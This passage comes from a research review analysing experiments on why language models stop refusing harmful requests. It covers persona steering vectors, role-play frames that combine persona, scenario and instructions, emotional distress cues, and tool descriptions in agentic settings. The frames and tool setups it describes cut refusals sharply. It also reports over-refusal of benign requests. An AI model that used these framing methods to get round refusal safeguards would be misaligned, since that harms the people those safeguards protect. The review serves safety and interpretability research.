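| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
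| Same, persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Same, persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a late gate. In their view, the model computes the refusal signal as usual, and the persona determines in late layers whether the signal reaches the answer. Their main evidence is the restoration at layer 20, but this mostly just reverses the steering. The failure at layer 18 is equally uninformative, because removal there comes before the vector is present. They also describe the random control as being at the same layer as the 96.8% result, but it was at layer 22.

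Removing the persona direction at layer 22, after two further layers had processed the steered state, still recovered 0.88 of Llama's lost refusals, so most of the vector's effect on refusal depended on what later layers did with it. Removal at layer 24 recovered 0.50, so part of the effect had probably moved into other directions by then. In Qwen, the recovery was 1.18 at layer 22 and only 0.17 at layer 24. A value above 1 means that the model refused more often than it did without steering, so removing the persona direction may raise refusals by itself. Zhong and Li did not test the removal without first adding the vector.

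These results describe how quickly the model uses a vector added at layer 20. They can't show that personas act late, because a vector added at layer 20 can't affect earlier layers. A better test would add the vector at an early layer, or use persona text, and then check whether removal at layer 22 still restores refusal.

A second argument for the late gate is that adding the refusal direction back in Llama restored more refusals at later layers. The refusal rate rose to 42.8% at layer 22 and to 65.5% at layers 22 and 24 together, but only to 2.6% at an earlier layer. However, although Zhong and Li's classification counted 95.8% of the outputs from the earlier layer as harmful, another judge found almost no usable harmful information in them, with an average leakage score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate kind of failure, so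 the low refusal rate there is poor evidence about where the persona acts.

They also measured the angle between the persona and refusal directions. The cosine similarity at layer 20 was −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen, fairly close to a right angle, and they argue that the persona vector therefore can't work by cancelling the refusal signal. That depends on the length of the vector. Adding a vector $v$ to a hidden state $x$ changes the projection onto the refusal direction $r$ as follows:

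$$r \cdot (x + v) = r \cdot x + \lVert v \rVert \cos(v, r).$$

In an invented example, the projection onto $r$ is 7 and the model refuses when it is above 4. Adding a vector of length 20 whose cosine with $r$ is −0.18 lowers the projection by 3.6, to 3.4, so the model no longer refuses. Zhong and Li write in their appendix that the persona vector has a component that opposes refusal. Adding only the part of the vector perpendicular to $r$ would show how much of the effect remains without that component.

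It is also doubtful that the vector represents a character. Zhong and Li built it by contrasting system prompts that tell the model to answer everything fully with prompts that tell it to withhold information or refuse. The vector may therefore contain a learned response to instructions about refusing. Joad and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of refusal, so the direction for this response could be nearly at right angles to the usual refusal direction.

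When Llama was steered, 42.2% of its outputs counted as harmful answers and 56.2% as "degenerate", which Zhong and Li treat as broken or partly leaking text. But this label covers any output that contains no listed refusal phrase and that neither safety classifier flags. It applied to 25.9% of Qwen's outputs even without steering, and the steered models gave coherent answers to all 50 harmless test prompts. Some of the 56.2% may therefore be evasive replies without the usual apology, in which case the true refusal rate under steering was above 1.6%.

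There is less evidence from actual persona text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured hidden states along a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other roles. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen 3 32B to act as a broker of inside information, and the projections started far from the assistant end. Later requests for ordinary explanations gradually brought them back. The text shifted the hidden states along this direction, but Zhong and Li used a different one. Their persona vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with their own version of the assistant direction, so it probably captures something else.

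Bosco and Srinivasan measured the average change that role-play text makes to the hidden states for harmful prompts. Such text usually contains more than a persona, so the change can't be attributed to the persona alone. The change pointed away from refusal in all the non-transformer models they tested, as Zhong and Li's vector does, but towards refusal in transformers. The measurements came from different sites in the two kinds of model, which may explain part of the contrast. Role-play text might also look suspicious enough to raise the refusal signal. Still, real role-play text in a transformer can evidently shift the hidden states in a very different direction from an injected compliance vector.

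### Distress before a harmless request

A user's mood should also rarely affect whether a request is acceptable. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a sentence about the user's feelings before each of 256 benign and 256 harmful requests from existing test sets. Each request had a distressed version and a calm version with similar sentence structure. For example, the user's thoughts might be racing in one and settled in the other. Because the sentence came before the request, it could alter the request's hidden states.

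On the benign validation requests, user distress raised the refusal rate from 17.19% to 21.35% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.25% to 22.91% in Qwen3-8B. In one case, Qwen3 wrote the calm user a story about a character who uses heroin, but refused the anxious user and recommended professional support. The refusal rate for harmful requests did not change consistently, though the models already refused nearly all of them.

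Llama's increase is small. In a separate test on calm requests, pushing its hidden states in a random direction lowered refusals by 5.73 points, more than distress raised them. Qwen3's increase is much larger, but its size is uncertain. Based on the rates for the three source datasets, Qwen3 refused 27 of the 128 distressed requests, but annotators who read the full responses found only 18 that failed to answer, so some of the counted refusals must have contained an answer. Because the comparison is between distress and calm, it does not show how either sentence compares with no sentence.

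Miao and colleagues looked for the cause in the hidden states at the last input position, using the layer where a probe best separated refusals from answers (layer 22 in Llama and 25 in Qwen3). On average, distress moved these hidden states towards refusal. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 features aligned with the refusal direction and calculated how much distress changed those features on average. Subtracting that change from the distressed prompts' hidden states tests whether it contributed to the refusals.

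Distress raised the score for refusal words over answer words by 0.73 in Llama and 3.23 in Qwen3. At its natural size, the subtraction reduced these increases to 0.61 and 2.09, whereas a random vector of the same length left them at 0.75 and 3.40. The shift in these features therefore seems to explain about a sixth of distress's effect on the first word in Llama and a third in Qwen3.

The effect on complete responses is smaller still. Miao and colleagues report that subtracting the real vector lowered refusals by 2.60 percentage points in Llama and 4.94 in Qwen3, while subtracting the random vector lowered them by 1.82 points in both. These comparisons appear to mix two kinds of average. The starting rates of 21.35% and 22.91% weight the three datasets equally, although one is twice as large as the others. The rates after the random subtraction instead match simple counts of 25 and 27 refusals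 out of 128, and the dataset figures imply the same counts before any subtraction. If the averages were mixed in this way, the random vector left the total number of refusals unchanged, and the real vector removed one refusal in Llama and four in Qwen3.

The refusal signal may still be important despite a weak result here, because the edit affected only one layer at one position. The distressed sentence had already altered the request's hidden states, and attention heads in later layers could copy information from those states to the decision position again. A probe at the end of the user's message separated refusals from answers almost as well as one at the last position (0.988 and 0.998 in Llama, where 1 is perfect), so relevant information was available there too. Repeating the subtraction at the request tokens would show whether the missing part of the effect comes from them.

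In their main results, Miao and colleagues subtracted 20 times the estimated change in Llama and 10 times in Qwen3, which lowered refusals of benign requests to 7.29% in both models. Llama's rate for calm users was 17.19%, so the stronger edit makes it less likely to refuse than it would be without any distress. Miao and colleagues state in an appendix that these amplified results should not be read as cancelling the natural shift.

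*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) built two steering directions from emotional texts, one running from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to agitated. Steering towards agitation lowered refusals on a set of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Steering towards calm raised refusals on XSTest's prompts from 8% to 86%. Random directions had no systematic effect. These results seem to conflict with Miao and colleagues' experiment, in which distressed text increased refusals, because distress is an agitated state. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, so a difference in models can't explain the conflict.

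Sun and colleagues suggest that their steering acts on vocabulary. Words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", lie in a different emotional region from words that open a helpful answer, so making the output more agitated directly lowers the probability of the refusal words. This would not require the model to judge the request or the user differently. A sentence about the user's distress gives the model information about the person asking. The model may respond to an anxious user with comfort and caution, as it did in the heroin example, without its own wording becoming agitated. Yildirim's finding that a mental health disclosure often raised refusals fits this explanation, though neither study tested it. Measuring Sun and colleagues' two directions on Miao and colleagues' paired prompts would show whether distressed text moves the hidden states towards agitation.

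## Role-play framing

A role-play prompt gives the model a persona through ordinary text, usually along with a scenario and instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play frames, each with all three, and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. The harmful requests came from two public datasets, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400).

All four frames state the request openly. Without a frame, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and the collection. With a frame, they refused 0% to 10.4%, averaged over the four frames.

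### What each part contributes

To separate the parts, the researchers ran every combination of them, keeping the system message the same throughout. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both collections and all four frames:

| Parts present | Harmful answers | Refusals | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
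| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Each part has little effect alone. Adding the scenario raises the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 points for a bare request, but by 39.4 points when the instructions are already there. The refusal rate also doesn't determine the rate of harmful answers. The persona with the scenario leads to nearly the same refusal rate as the scenario with the instructions, but its rate of harmful answers is 15 points lower, because many of the responses neither refuse nor give real help.

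The parts seem to depend on each other in the table, but their effects could simply add up inside the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for refusing exceeds the score for answering by 3, and that each part lowers this margin by 2. With one part, the margin is 1 and the model refuses. With two, the margin is −1 and the model answers. A third part lowers the margin again, but the model still answers, so the output doesn't show the change.

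The four-model averages fit this picture. Without a persona, scenario and instructions together raised harmful answers by 35.0 points more than the sum of their separate effects. With a persona, the combined increase was 9.2 points less than the sum, as expected if many requests had already crossed the line. But the labels are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The judges marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain, and a worst-case relabelling of those and the "other" responses could reverse the sign of either figure. Even then, the large increases from adding the scenario to the instructions, or the instructions to the scenario, would stay positive.

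### A score for the surviving contrast

For the internal measurements, Chowdhury and colleagues put each harmful request and its harmless twin into the same frame. At a given layer and position, let $\delta$ be the average hidden state for the harmful requests minus the average for their twins, all inside the frame. Let $r$ now stand for the same difference without the frame. The score is

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2},$$

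where $\langle \delta, r\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It gives the fraction of the unframed contrast that survives along its original direction.

If a model's hidden states have only two numbers and $r = (4, 0)$, then $\lVert r\rVert^2 = 16$. A framed contrast of $(4, 0)$ scores 1, and one of $(0.4, 0)$ scores 0.1. A framed contrast of $(4, 3)$ also scores 1, so a score of 1 means that the old contrast is intact, but the frame may still have added something new. A framed contrast of $(0, 3)$ scores 0 although the model still separates the two groups along another direction, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that the information is gone.

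The score also doesn't show which group moved. Suppose the harmful requests average 5 along $r$ and their twins average 1. A contrast of 0.4 could come from the harmful requests falling to 1.4 or from the twins rising to 4.6. At the decision position, the twins are unlikely to have moved towards refusal, since the three models with refusal figures for the twins refused at most 2.2% of them under any frame.

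### The request and the decision position

The next table gives the AdvBench scores, averaged over the frames and the last quarter of the layers. "Lost" covers requests that the model refused without the frame but not with it, and "kept" covers those it refused both times. Qwen3 has no "kept" score because it had no refusals of that kind.

| Model | Request, lost | Request, kept | Decision position, lost | Decision position, kept |
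|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

In the three models with both groups, where refusal disappeared, 0.75 to 0.80 of the contrast between harmful and harmless survived at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 survived at the decision position. Where refusal held, 0.26 to 0.30 survived at the decision position. HarmBench gave somewhat higher scores in the same order. Chowdhury and colleagues use the term "safety-relay attenuation" for a contrast that is still strong at the request but weak where the answer begins.

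The fall at the decision position is largely to be expected. Without a frame, the model refuses all of these harmful requests and answers nearly all the twins, so $r$ at that position is largely the difference between being about to refuse and being about to answer. Once the model answers both, that difference more or less has to shrink. The high score at the request is more informative. It held up about equally well whether or not the model still refused, so the contrast there evidently doesn't determine which refusals a frame will remove.

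The model still refused some requests under role-play framing even though the contrast at the decision position was less than a third of its usual size, so a weak contrast there doesn't by itself produce an answer. The scores are group averages, and a request near the boundary between refusal and answer may need only a little contrast to be refused.

A score can be low because the contrast is shorter, rotated, or both. In Llama, the contrast at the request kept 99% of its unframed length and had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the unframed contrast. At the decision position, it kept 29% of its length, and the similarity was 0.47. Researchers could compare lost and kept refusals in 20 combinations of model, collection and frame. Relative to its unframed length, the contrast was shorter for lost refusals in all 20, but it was more rotated for them in only 13. Framing therefore mostly moves the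 states of harmful and harmless requests closer together, though a probe might still separate them.

*HARC* describes a similar dissociation without using matched twins. The researchers projected prompts onto a harmfulness direction at the request and a refusal direction at the decision position, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Persona framing lowered the refusal projection and left the harmfulness projection high. An attack that rewords the request lowered harmfulness and left refusal high, while one that disguises the request as code lowered both. Role-play therefore affects these projections differently from at least some other attacks. However, the main comparison includes no harmless requests inside the persona frame, so the frame's wording could account for some of the high harmfulness projection.

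The pattern also appeared with automatically generated role-play prompts. Successful attacks on three models had average scores of 0.88 to 0.94 at the request and 0.05 to 0.09 at the decision position, this time over all layers. In Llama-3.1-70B, under one of the four written frames, requests that went from refusal to a harmful answer scored 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the decision position. Requests that the model still refused scored 0.17 at the decision position.

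### Different text, different system messages

The instructions come after the request, so they can affect the hidden states only at the later position. The architecture therefore guarantees part of the high score at the request, and the gap between the two positions doesn't show that a signal was lost between them. The persona and the scenario's introduction come before the request and could have reduced the contrast there, so it is informative that at least three-quarters of it remained.

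None of the frame versions is a neutral text of the same length, so the study doesn't show how much any long text would weaken the contrast at the decision position. Comparing lost with kept refusals helps a little, because both groups came from the same frames, and length alone would not explain why one group scored two or three times as high as the other.

In Llama and the two Qwen models, some of the fall could also come from the change of system message noted earlier.

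Gemma had no system message in either condition and still scored 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the decision position, so the pattern doesn't depend on removing a system message. Because these scores are close to Llama's, the system message is unlikely to account for most of the effect in the other models, although Gemma's results can't show how much it contributes there. The text available at the two positions also differs in Gemma, so its results don't help rule out that difference as a cause.

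A keyword screen sorted Gemma's responses into refusals and answers, and recorded refusals for only 52.7% of the unframed AdvBench requests. In a later run on about half of those requests, judge models recorded refusals for 98.8%. The later run used newly generated responses, but a gap that large suggests the screen missed many refusals. Under a frame, a missed refusal would be counted in the "lost" group and make the two groups look more alike, so this error probably reduced the measured difference in Gemma rather than creating it.

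### Putting the contrast back

To test whether restoring the weakened contrast would bring refusals back, Chowdhury and colleagues added a multiple of $r - \delta$, the part of the contrast that the frame had removed, to the hidden states at the decision position of framed harmful prompts. They edited one layer at a time. At the best layer and strength, Llama refused 100% of the requests under every frame in both collections. Gemma's best refusal rates on AdvBench ranged from 92.3% to 100%, and Qwen2.5's from 71.1% to 100%. They also removed the component along $r$ from the hidden states of unframed prompts, and the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of the requests they had previously refused.

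Both tests show that hidden states at the decision position influence refusal. They are weaker evidence that the natural loss of contrast removes refusal. The best repairs added 1.5 to 3 times the missing amount, and the strongest results in the opposite test came from reversing the component rather than only removing it. The researchers also built the vectors from the same requests they tested them on, and reported the best of many settings.

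More importantly, they applied the repair only to harmful prompts, so a push that makes the model refuse everything would also score 100%. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) raises the same concern with a related attack that supplies the opening of the answer. Swapping in an average harmful hidden state at the position where the response begins restored refusal completely, but so did swapping in an average *benign* state.

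Results for Qwen3 are more mixed. At the one strength tested, the best repair on AdvBench raised refusal by 99.2 points under one frame but by only 0.2 points under another. Removing the component along $r$ lowered refusal of unframed requests by at most 6.4 points on AdvBench, but by 33.7 points for one set of HarmBench requests. Refusal in Qwen3 seems to depend on more than this contrast, at least for the more blatant requests.

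### The cost to harmless requests

The steering experiment described earlier, which pushed against the average change that one part of the frame makes, did include the harmless twins. The figures are changes in harmful answers, in percentage points, averaged over two frames and two separately edited layers:

| Effect reversed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, no persona in prompt | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
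| Scenario, persona in prompt | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Instructions, no persona in prompt | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Instructions, persona in prompt | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |

The edits had far less effect when a persona was present, except for the scenario edit in Gemma. Without a persona, the scenario edit raised refusals of the harmless twins the most, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

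Llama's 33.5-point rise in refusals of harmless requests is an average of two quite different results. At one of the edited layers, harmful answers fell by 31.0 and 24.8 points in the two frames, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.2 and 0.4. At the next layer, harmful answers fell by 91.1 and 70.9 points, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 65.5 and 67.1. The larger drop in harmful answers is therefore mostly due to the model refusing more requests of every kind. The results at the first layer are better evidence that reversing the scenario's effect can act on harmful requests in particular.

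The edit made Gemma refuse harmless requests, but the harm is harder to assess because its answers to these requests inside the frames were often poor already. Under one frame, 81.8% of them were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9.3% were useful. After the edit at one layer, Gemma refused every harmless request, yet the judge rated 43.4% of the responses useful, since a refusal can include safe advice. The edit therefore caused needless refusals but took away few good answers.

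Bosco and Srinivasan also found that pushing the model towards refusal wasn't enough against role-play. Harmful answers fell to 38.0% with that push alone and to 17.5% when they also suppressed a persona direction.

### Three heads in one layer

To find where the scenario acts, Chowdhury and colleagues examined smaller components of Llama-3.1-8B, using AdvBench and one role-play frame without its persona. In the three-head swap mentioned earlier, both prompts contained the instructions, but only one contained the scenario. Replacing the three heads' outputs in the scenario prompt with those from the no-scenario prompt lowered harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6) and raised refusals by 62.8 points.

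The same heads produced a fall of 81.2 points on the 32 requests used to select them, which shows how much selection can inflate a result. On a separate checking set, the fall was 55.5 points, almost the same as on the final 258 requests, so the smaller figure looks stable.

Replacing the whole attention output of that layer reduced harmful answers by only 37.2 points, less than replacing three of its heads. Other heads in the layer must partly counteract these three, and swapping the outputs of one random group of three raised harmful answers by 16.3 points. A search by whole layers would therefore have underestimated the three heads' effect. One of them seems especially important, since replacing it alone reduced harmful answers by 46.9 points in the selection set.

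The reverse swap raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, an asymmetry that either redundant components or a simple threshold could produce. The comparisons with a persona in the prompt favour the threshold. For whole attention and MLP outputs, the researchers ran the swaps both ways, with and without the persona:

| Part and site | No persona: effect removed | No persona: effect inserted | Persona: effect removed | Persona: effect inserted |
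|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, attention | −37.2 | +10.9 | −8.5 | +24.4 |
| Scenario, MLP | −23.3 | +7.0 | −5.4 | +26.7 |
| Instructions, MLP | −33.3 | +10.9 | −11.2 | +28.7 |

Without a persona, removing the effect changes more than adding it, but with a persona this asymmetry reverses at the same sites. This is as expected if the model answers once a prompt passes a threshold. A persona moves every prompt closer to an answer, so the prompt without the scenario is now near the threshold and a small change is enough to cross it. The complete frame is so far past the threshold that restoring one site can't bring it back. Redundancy may also exist, but it could explain the table alone only if it changed with the persona.

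The head replacement raised refusals of harmless requests by at most 0.4 points, far less than the scenario edit did. This doesn't yet show that the replacement is harmless, because only 14.3% of the answers to those requests were useful before any change, which left little good behaviour to lose.

### No complete pathway

The instructions act partly through other components. Replacing the output of one earlier MLP cut harmful answers by 33.3 points (interval 27.5 to 39.3), and replacing three heads two layers later cut them by 29.5. The MLP may feed those heads. On a set of 32 requests, replacing the MLP output cut harmful answers by 40.6 points, replacing the heads cut them by 34.4, and replacing both cut them by 53.1. The joint effect is well below the sum of the separate effects, so the two overlap.

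If the MLP worked through the heads, replacing its output while holding the heads at their original values should have had a smaller effect, but the fall stayed at 40.6 points. Holding random heads at their original values reduced the fall slightly, to 34.4 points. The overlap may again come from the threshold, since a request can stop producing a harmful answer only once.

A similar search after the scenario heads also found no route. Holding one later MLP at its original output reduced the heads' effect from 40.6 to 28.1 points, but holding a neighbouring MLP, chosen as a control, reduced it by the same amount. Later components can compensate for one another, as in *The Hydra Effect*, so these failed searches don't prove that the sites are independent.

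It is also unclear what the scenario heads respond to. The researchers tested whether the heads distinguish a prompt to carry out an activity from a prompt to analyse it. Moving the heads' outputs from the first kind of prompt to the second cut harmful answers by 43.8 to 59.4 points, far more than moving the outputs of random heads did. However, moving the scenario heads' outputs between two prompts that both asked for analysis also reduced harmful answers by 12.5 points in one case and increased them by 25.0 in another. The heads are sensitive to wording, and the difference between doing and analysing may be only part of what they respond to.

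*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the frame works by drawing these heads' attention away from the request. In its tests on prompts wrapped in other text, coarse measures such as the ratio of attention on the text before the request to attention on the request itself did not explain which prompts worked. Ablating carefully chosen heads reduced compliance and mostly preserved benign behaviour, but scaling the same heads up or down had weak and inconsistent effects. Attention totals don't measure what each head copies, so the token-by-token sum could still reveal a diversion that they miss.

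Chowdhury and colleagues also leave open whether the three scenario heads restore refusal by strengthening the contrast at the decision position or in some other way. Recomputing the score after the replacement, for both harmful requests and their twins, would test this directly.

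## Available tools and required answer formats

Ordinary text can lower refusal without any story or persona by changing the kind of output the model is supposed to produce. For example, a developer may list software tools the model can use, or a test may ask for a single letter instead of a written answer.

A tool description gives a tool's name, its purpose and the information it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured call, which the surrounding software carries out. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira gave tools to six leading models and found that models that refused harmful requests in text still attempted forbidden calls. Changing the system prompt altered the rate of these attempts by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

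### Five versions of each request

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the parts of the tool setting separately. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set for models that use tools, and ran five versions of each on eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The wording of the task itself stayed the same across versions.

The chat reference has a plain system prompt and a directive after the task to answer in prose. Agentic framing uses a system prompt about an autonomous assistant whose tools take real actions, but supplies no tools. The next two versions supply the tools while still asking for prose. One of them keeps the full agentic system prompt, which tells the model to act through tool calls, and the other leaves that instruction out. The last version has the full agentic prompt, the tools and a directive to act. These are the refusal rates for the models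 with the largest and smallest total drops, with the change from the reference and its 95% interval in brackets:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reference | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Agentic framing, no tools | 96.3% (+2.3; −0.5 to +5.7) | 94.0% (+0.5; −3.7 to +4.6) |
| Tools shown, no instruction to call them | 55.1% (−38.9; −48.8 to −29.3) | 87.1% (−6.4; −11.9 to −1.5) |
| Tools shown, full agentic prompt | 39.5% (−54.5; −63.7 to −45.4) | 85.0% (−8.5; −15.1 to −2.8) |
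| Tools shown, directive to act | 9.6% (−84.4; −90.8 to −77.5) | 78.0% (−15.5; −23.3 to −8.4) |

Agentic framing alone had no consistent effect on refusal across the eight models. The two largest changes, in Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, were increases of about 8 points. Showing the tools lowered refusal in every model, even though the directive still asked for prose. Depending on the model, showing the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop in refusal under the full agentic prompt.

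The directive to act lowered refusal by another 29.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Because it comes after the task, it can only affect hidden states at later positions. Tool descriptions usually come before the user's message, so they can also change the task's hidden states.

Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar drop in refusals across 250 privacy scenarios, where the harmful request was to send someone a third party's private information. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% with tools. The drop was small in the Gemma models and within the range of chance in gpt-oss-20b.

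### How much depends on the scoring

The scoring method changed along with the prompt. Without tools, a judge model decided whether a text answer was a refusal. With tools, the researchers checked whether the tested model had called one of the functions the task needs. The measured effect of showing tools therefore includes any difference between the two scoring methods.

AgentHarm's tasks ask for actions such as sending emails, which a model without tools can't perform. Rodríguez and colleagues excluded refusals that cite only a lack of access but kept those that give no reason. The next table adds up their categories for the chat reference and compares them with the version with a directive to act.

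| Model | Harmful, chat: all refusals | Harmful, chat: refusals citing harm | Harmless, chat: all refusals | Harmful, tools: all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 95.8% | 38.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 53.6% | 41.8% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 29.0% | 31.7% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 17.7% | 25.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 69.5% | 22.8% | 45.4% |
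| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 93.5% | 37.4% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 94.5% | 33.3% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 99.0% | 61.3% | 79.4% |

The models also refused 23% to 61% of *harmless* tasks in chat, so some of the chat refusals probably have little to do with harm. The breakdown by reason covers only the versions without tools, so it doesn't show how much less often the models refuse harmless tasks when the tools are available.

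If only chat refusals that cite harm are counted, the refusal rate is still lower with tools than in chat for seven models, but it is higher with tools for Llama-3.1-70B. That standard is too strict because the Llama models often refuse harmful requests without giving a reason. It also applies only to the chat refusals. A rougher correction takes the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B refused harmless tasks without giving a reason, 20.4%, and subtracts it from the model's chat refusal rate. This leaves 68.8% in chat and 60.7% with tools, which narrows the gap from about 28 points to about 8. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same correction leaves a gap of about 64 points.

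Judge errors matter most for Ministral. A second judge relabelled 40 chat answers per model and agreed with the first on 67.5% of Ministral's. The 32.5% disagreement is larger than the model's 27-point drop. The judges agreed on 72.5% of answers for Qwen3-8B, whose drop is 43 points, and on between 80% and 95% for the other six models.

Counting tool calls can miss later refusals, because a model may make a harmless first call, such as searching for a hotel, and then refuse. When the researchers let the tasks run to the end, Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.6% of them, compared with 7.5% after a single response. For each of the other seven models, the two rates differed by at most 7.1 percentage points. The two setups also differed in prompt format and available tools.

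A model can also refuse in words and make the call anyway. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open-weight models a tool that fetches a web page, and found that 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. If Qwen3-32B did this at the same rate in AgentHarm, a judge reading only its text would report about 53% refusal with tools instead of 29.5%. That is still far below its refusal rate in chat, and the call takes the action despite the written refusal.

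Conversely, a model that makes no tool call hasn't necessarily refused. In the experiments by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but gave a harmful answer without calling it for another 59.5%. This matters most for the versions of AgentHarm that show tools but ask for prose, because a model that follows the directive makes no call even when its answer is harmful. If the scoring counts all these answers as refusals, showing the tools weakens refusal more than the table indicates.

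Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used a stricter comparison. They wrote matched chat and tool versions of requests about finance, health care, education and law, and kept only those that a model had refused in chat. They then used fixed rules to check the model's tool calls for forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected records. Across five models, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless requests with tools, so false alarms can't explain much of this. However, the tool versions also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

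Overall, the drop is unlikely to be an artefact of scoring in most models, but its size is uncertain, especially in the Llama family.

### Readable harm and a higher threshold

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether the drop occurs because the model no longer recognises the request as harmful. They used separate harm directions for chat and tool prompts, both at the decision position. The chat direction still worked on tool prompts, and the tool direction worked about as well on chat prompts, ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one 73% to 94% of the time.

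The two directions differed, though. Their cosine similarity was between 0.22 and 0.71, while directions from separate halves of the requests within one setting had similarities of 0.94 to 0.99. Directions this different can still both separate harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, if harmless requests sit at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (3, 1) in chat and (1, 3) with tools, the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but each gives harmful requests the higher projection in both settings.

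Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness encoded at the last request token and refusal at the last template token. Rodríguez and colleagues measured harm only at the decision position, where the harm and refusal directions almost coincided. The similarity between the two was 76% to 97% of the maximum their data allowed. They used the harm direction because most of the models answered too few harmful requests in chat to give a reliable refusal direction. A high projection onto the harm direction may therefore mean that the model recognises harm, is about to refuse, or both.

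They next compared refusal rates at equal projections. With tools, the models carried out requests with low projections and refused those with high ones, with a nearly step-like change between the two. In chat, the models refused almost regardless of the projection. Among the third of requests with the lowest projections, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools. The gap was smaller among the third with the highest projections.

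The threshold, defined as the projection at which a model refuses half the time, was higher with tools than in chat for all eight models. In five of them, the chat threshold was below the projection of every harmful request tested, so the comparison gives only a minimum for the increase. The higher threshold partly restates the behaviour, because if refusal rises with the projection, a model that refuses nearly everything in chat and less with tools must have a higher threshold with tools. The analysis also shows that the requests the models stopped refusing were mostly ones they represent as less harmful.

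A test with machine-optimised suffixes fits this explanation, since refusals near a threshold should be easier to overcome. Among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, a fixed search overcame refusal more often with tools in all seven models tested. In Qwen3-8B, it succeeded in 92% of cases with tools and 25% without. But each model had only 8 to 12 such requests, and the search aimed for a different output in each setting.

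The tools also lowered the projection itself. In the dense models, where every MLP unit is available to every token, 81% to 100% of the requests had a lower projection with tools than in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues put little weight on this drop because of the earlier comparison with random directions. But a shift of ordinary size can change refusal if later layers use the harm direction but not most random ones.

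### Restoring the lost signal

In each of five models, Gupta and colleagues estimated a refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless chat prompts. The projection onto this direction at the decision position was lower with tools in every model except Llama, and a lower projection predicted an unsafe call in all five. To test the effect of the drop, they reset each projection to its value for the matching chat prompt, as in the edit described earlier, and counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

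| Model | Chat refusals before and after removing the direction | Prompts with unsafe calls | Unsafe calls that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 50% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 33% | 32% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 12% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66% → 100% | 13% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% → 59% | 61% | 13% |

Most of the unsafe calls remained after the projection was restored in every model except Gemma. If the lower projection fully explained the missing refusals, restoring it should have brought nearly all of them back. The remaining calls are consistent with a higher threshold for refusing, because the model still acted at a projection that had accompanied a refusal in chat.

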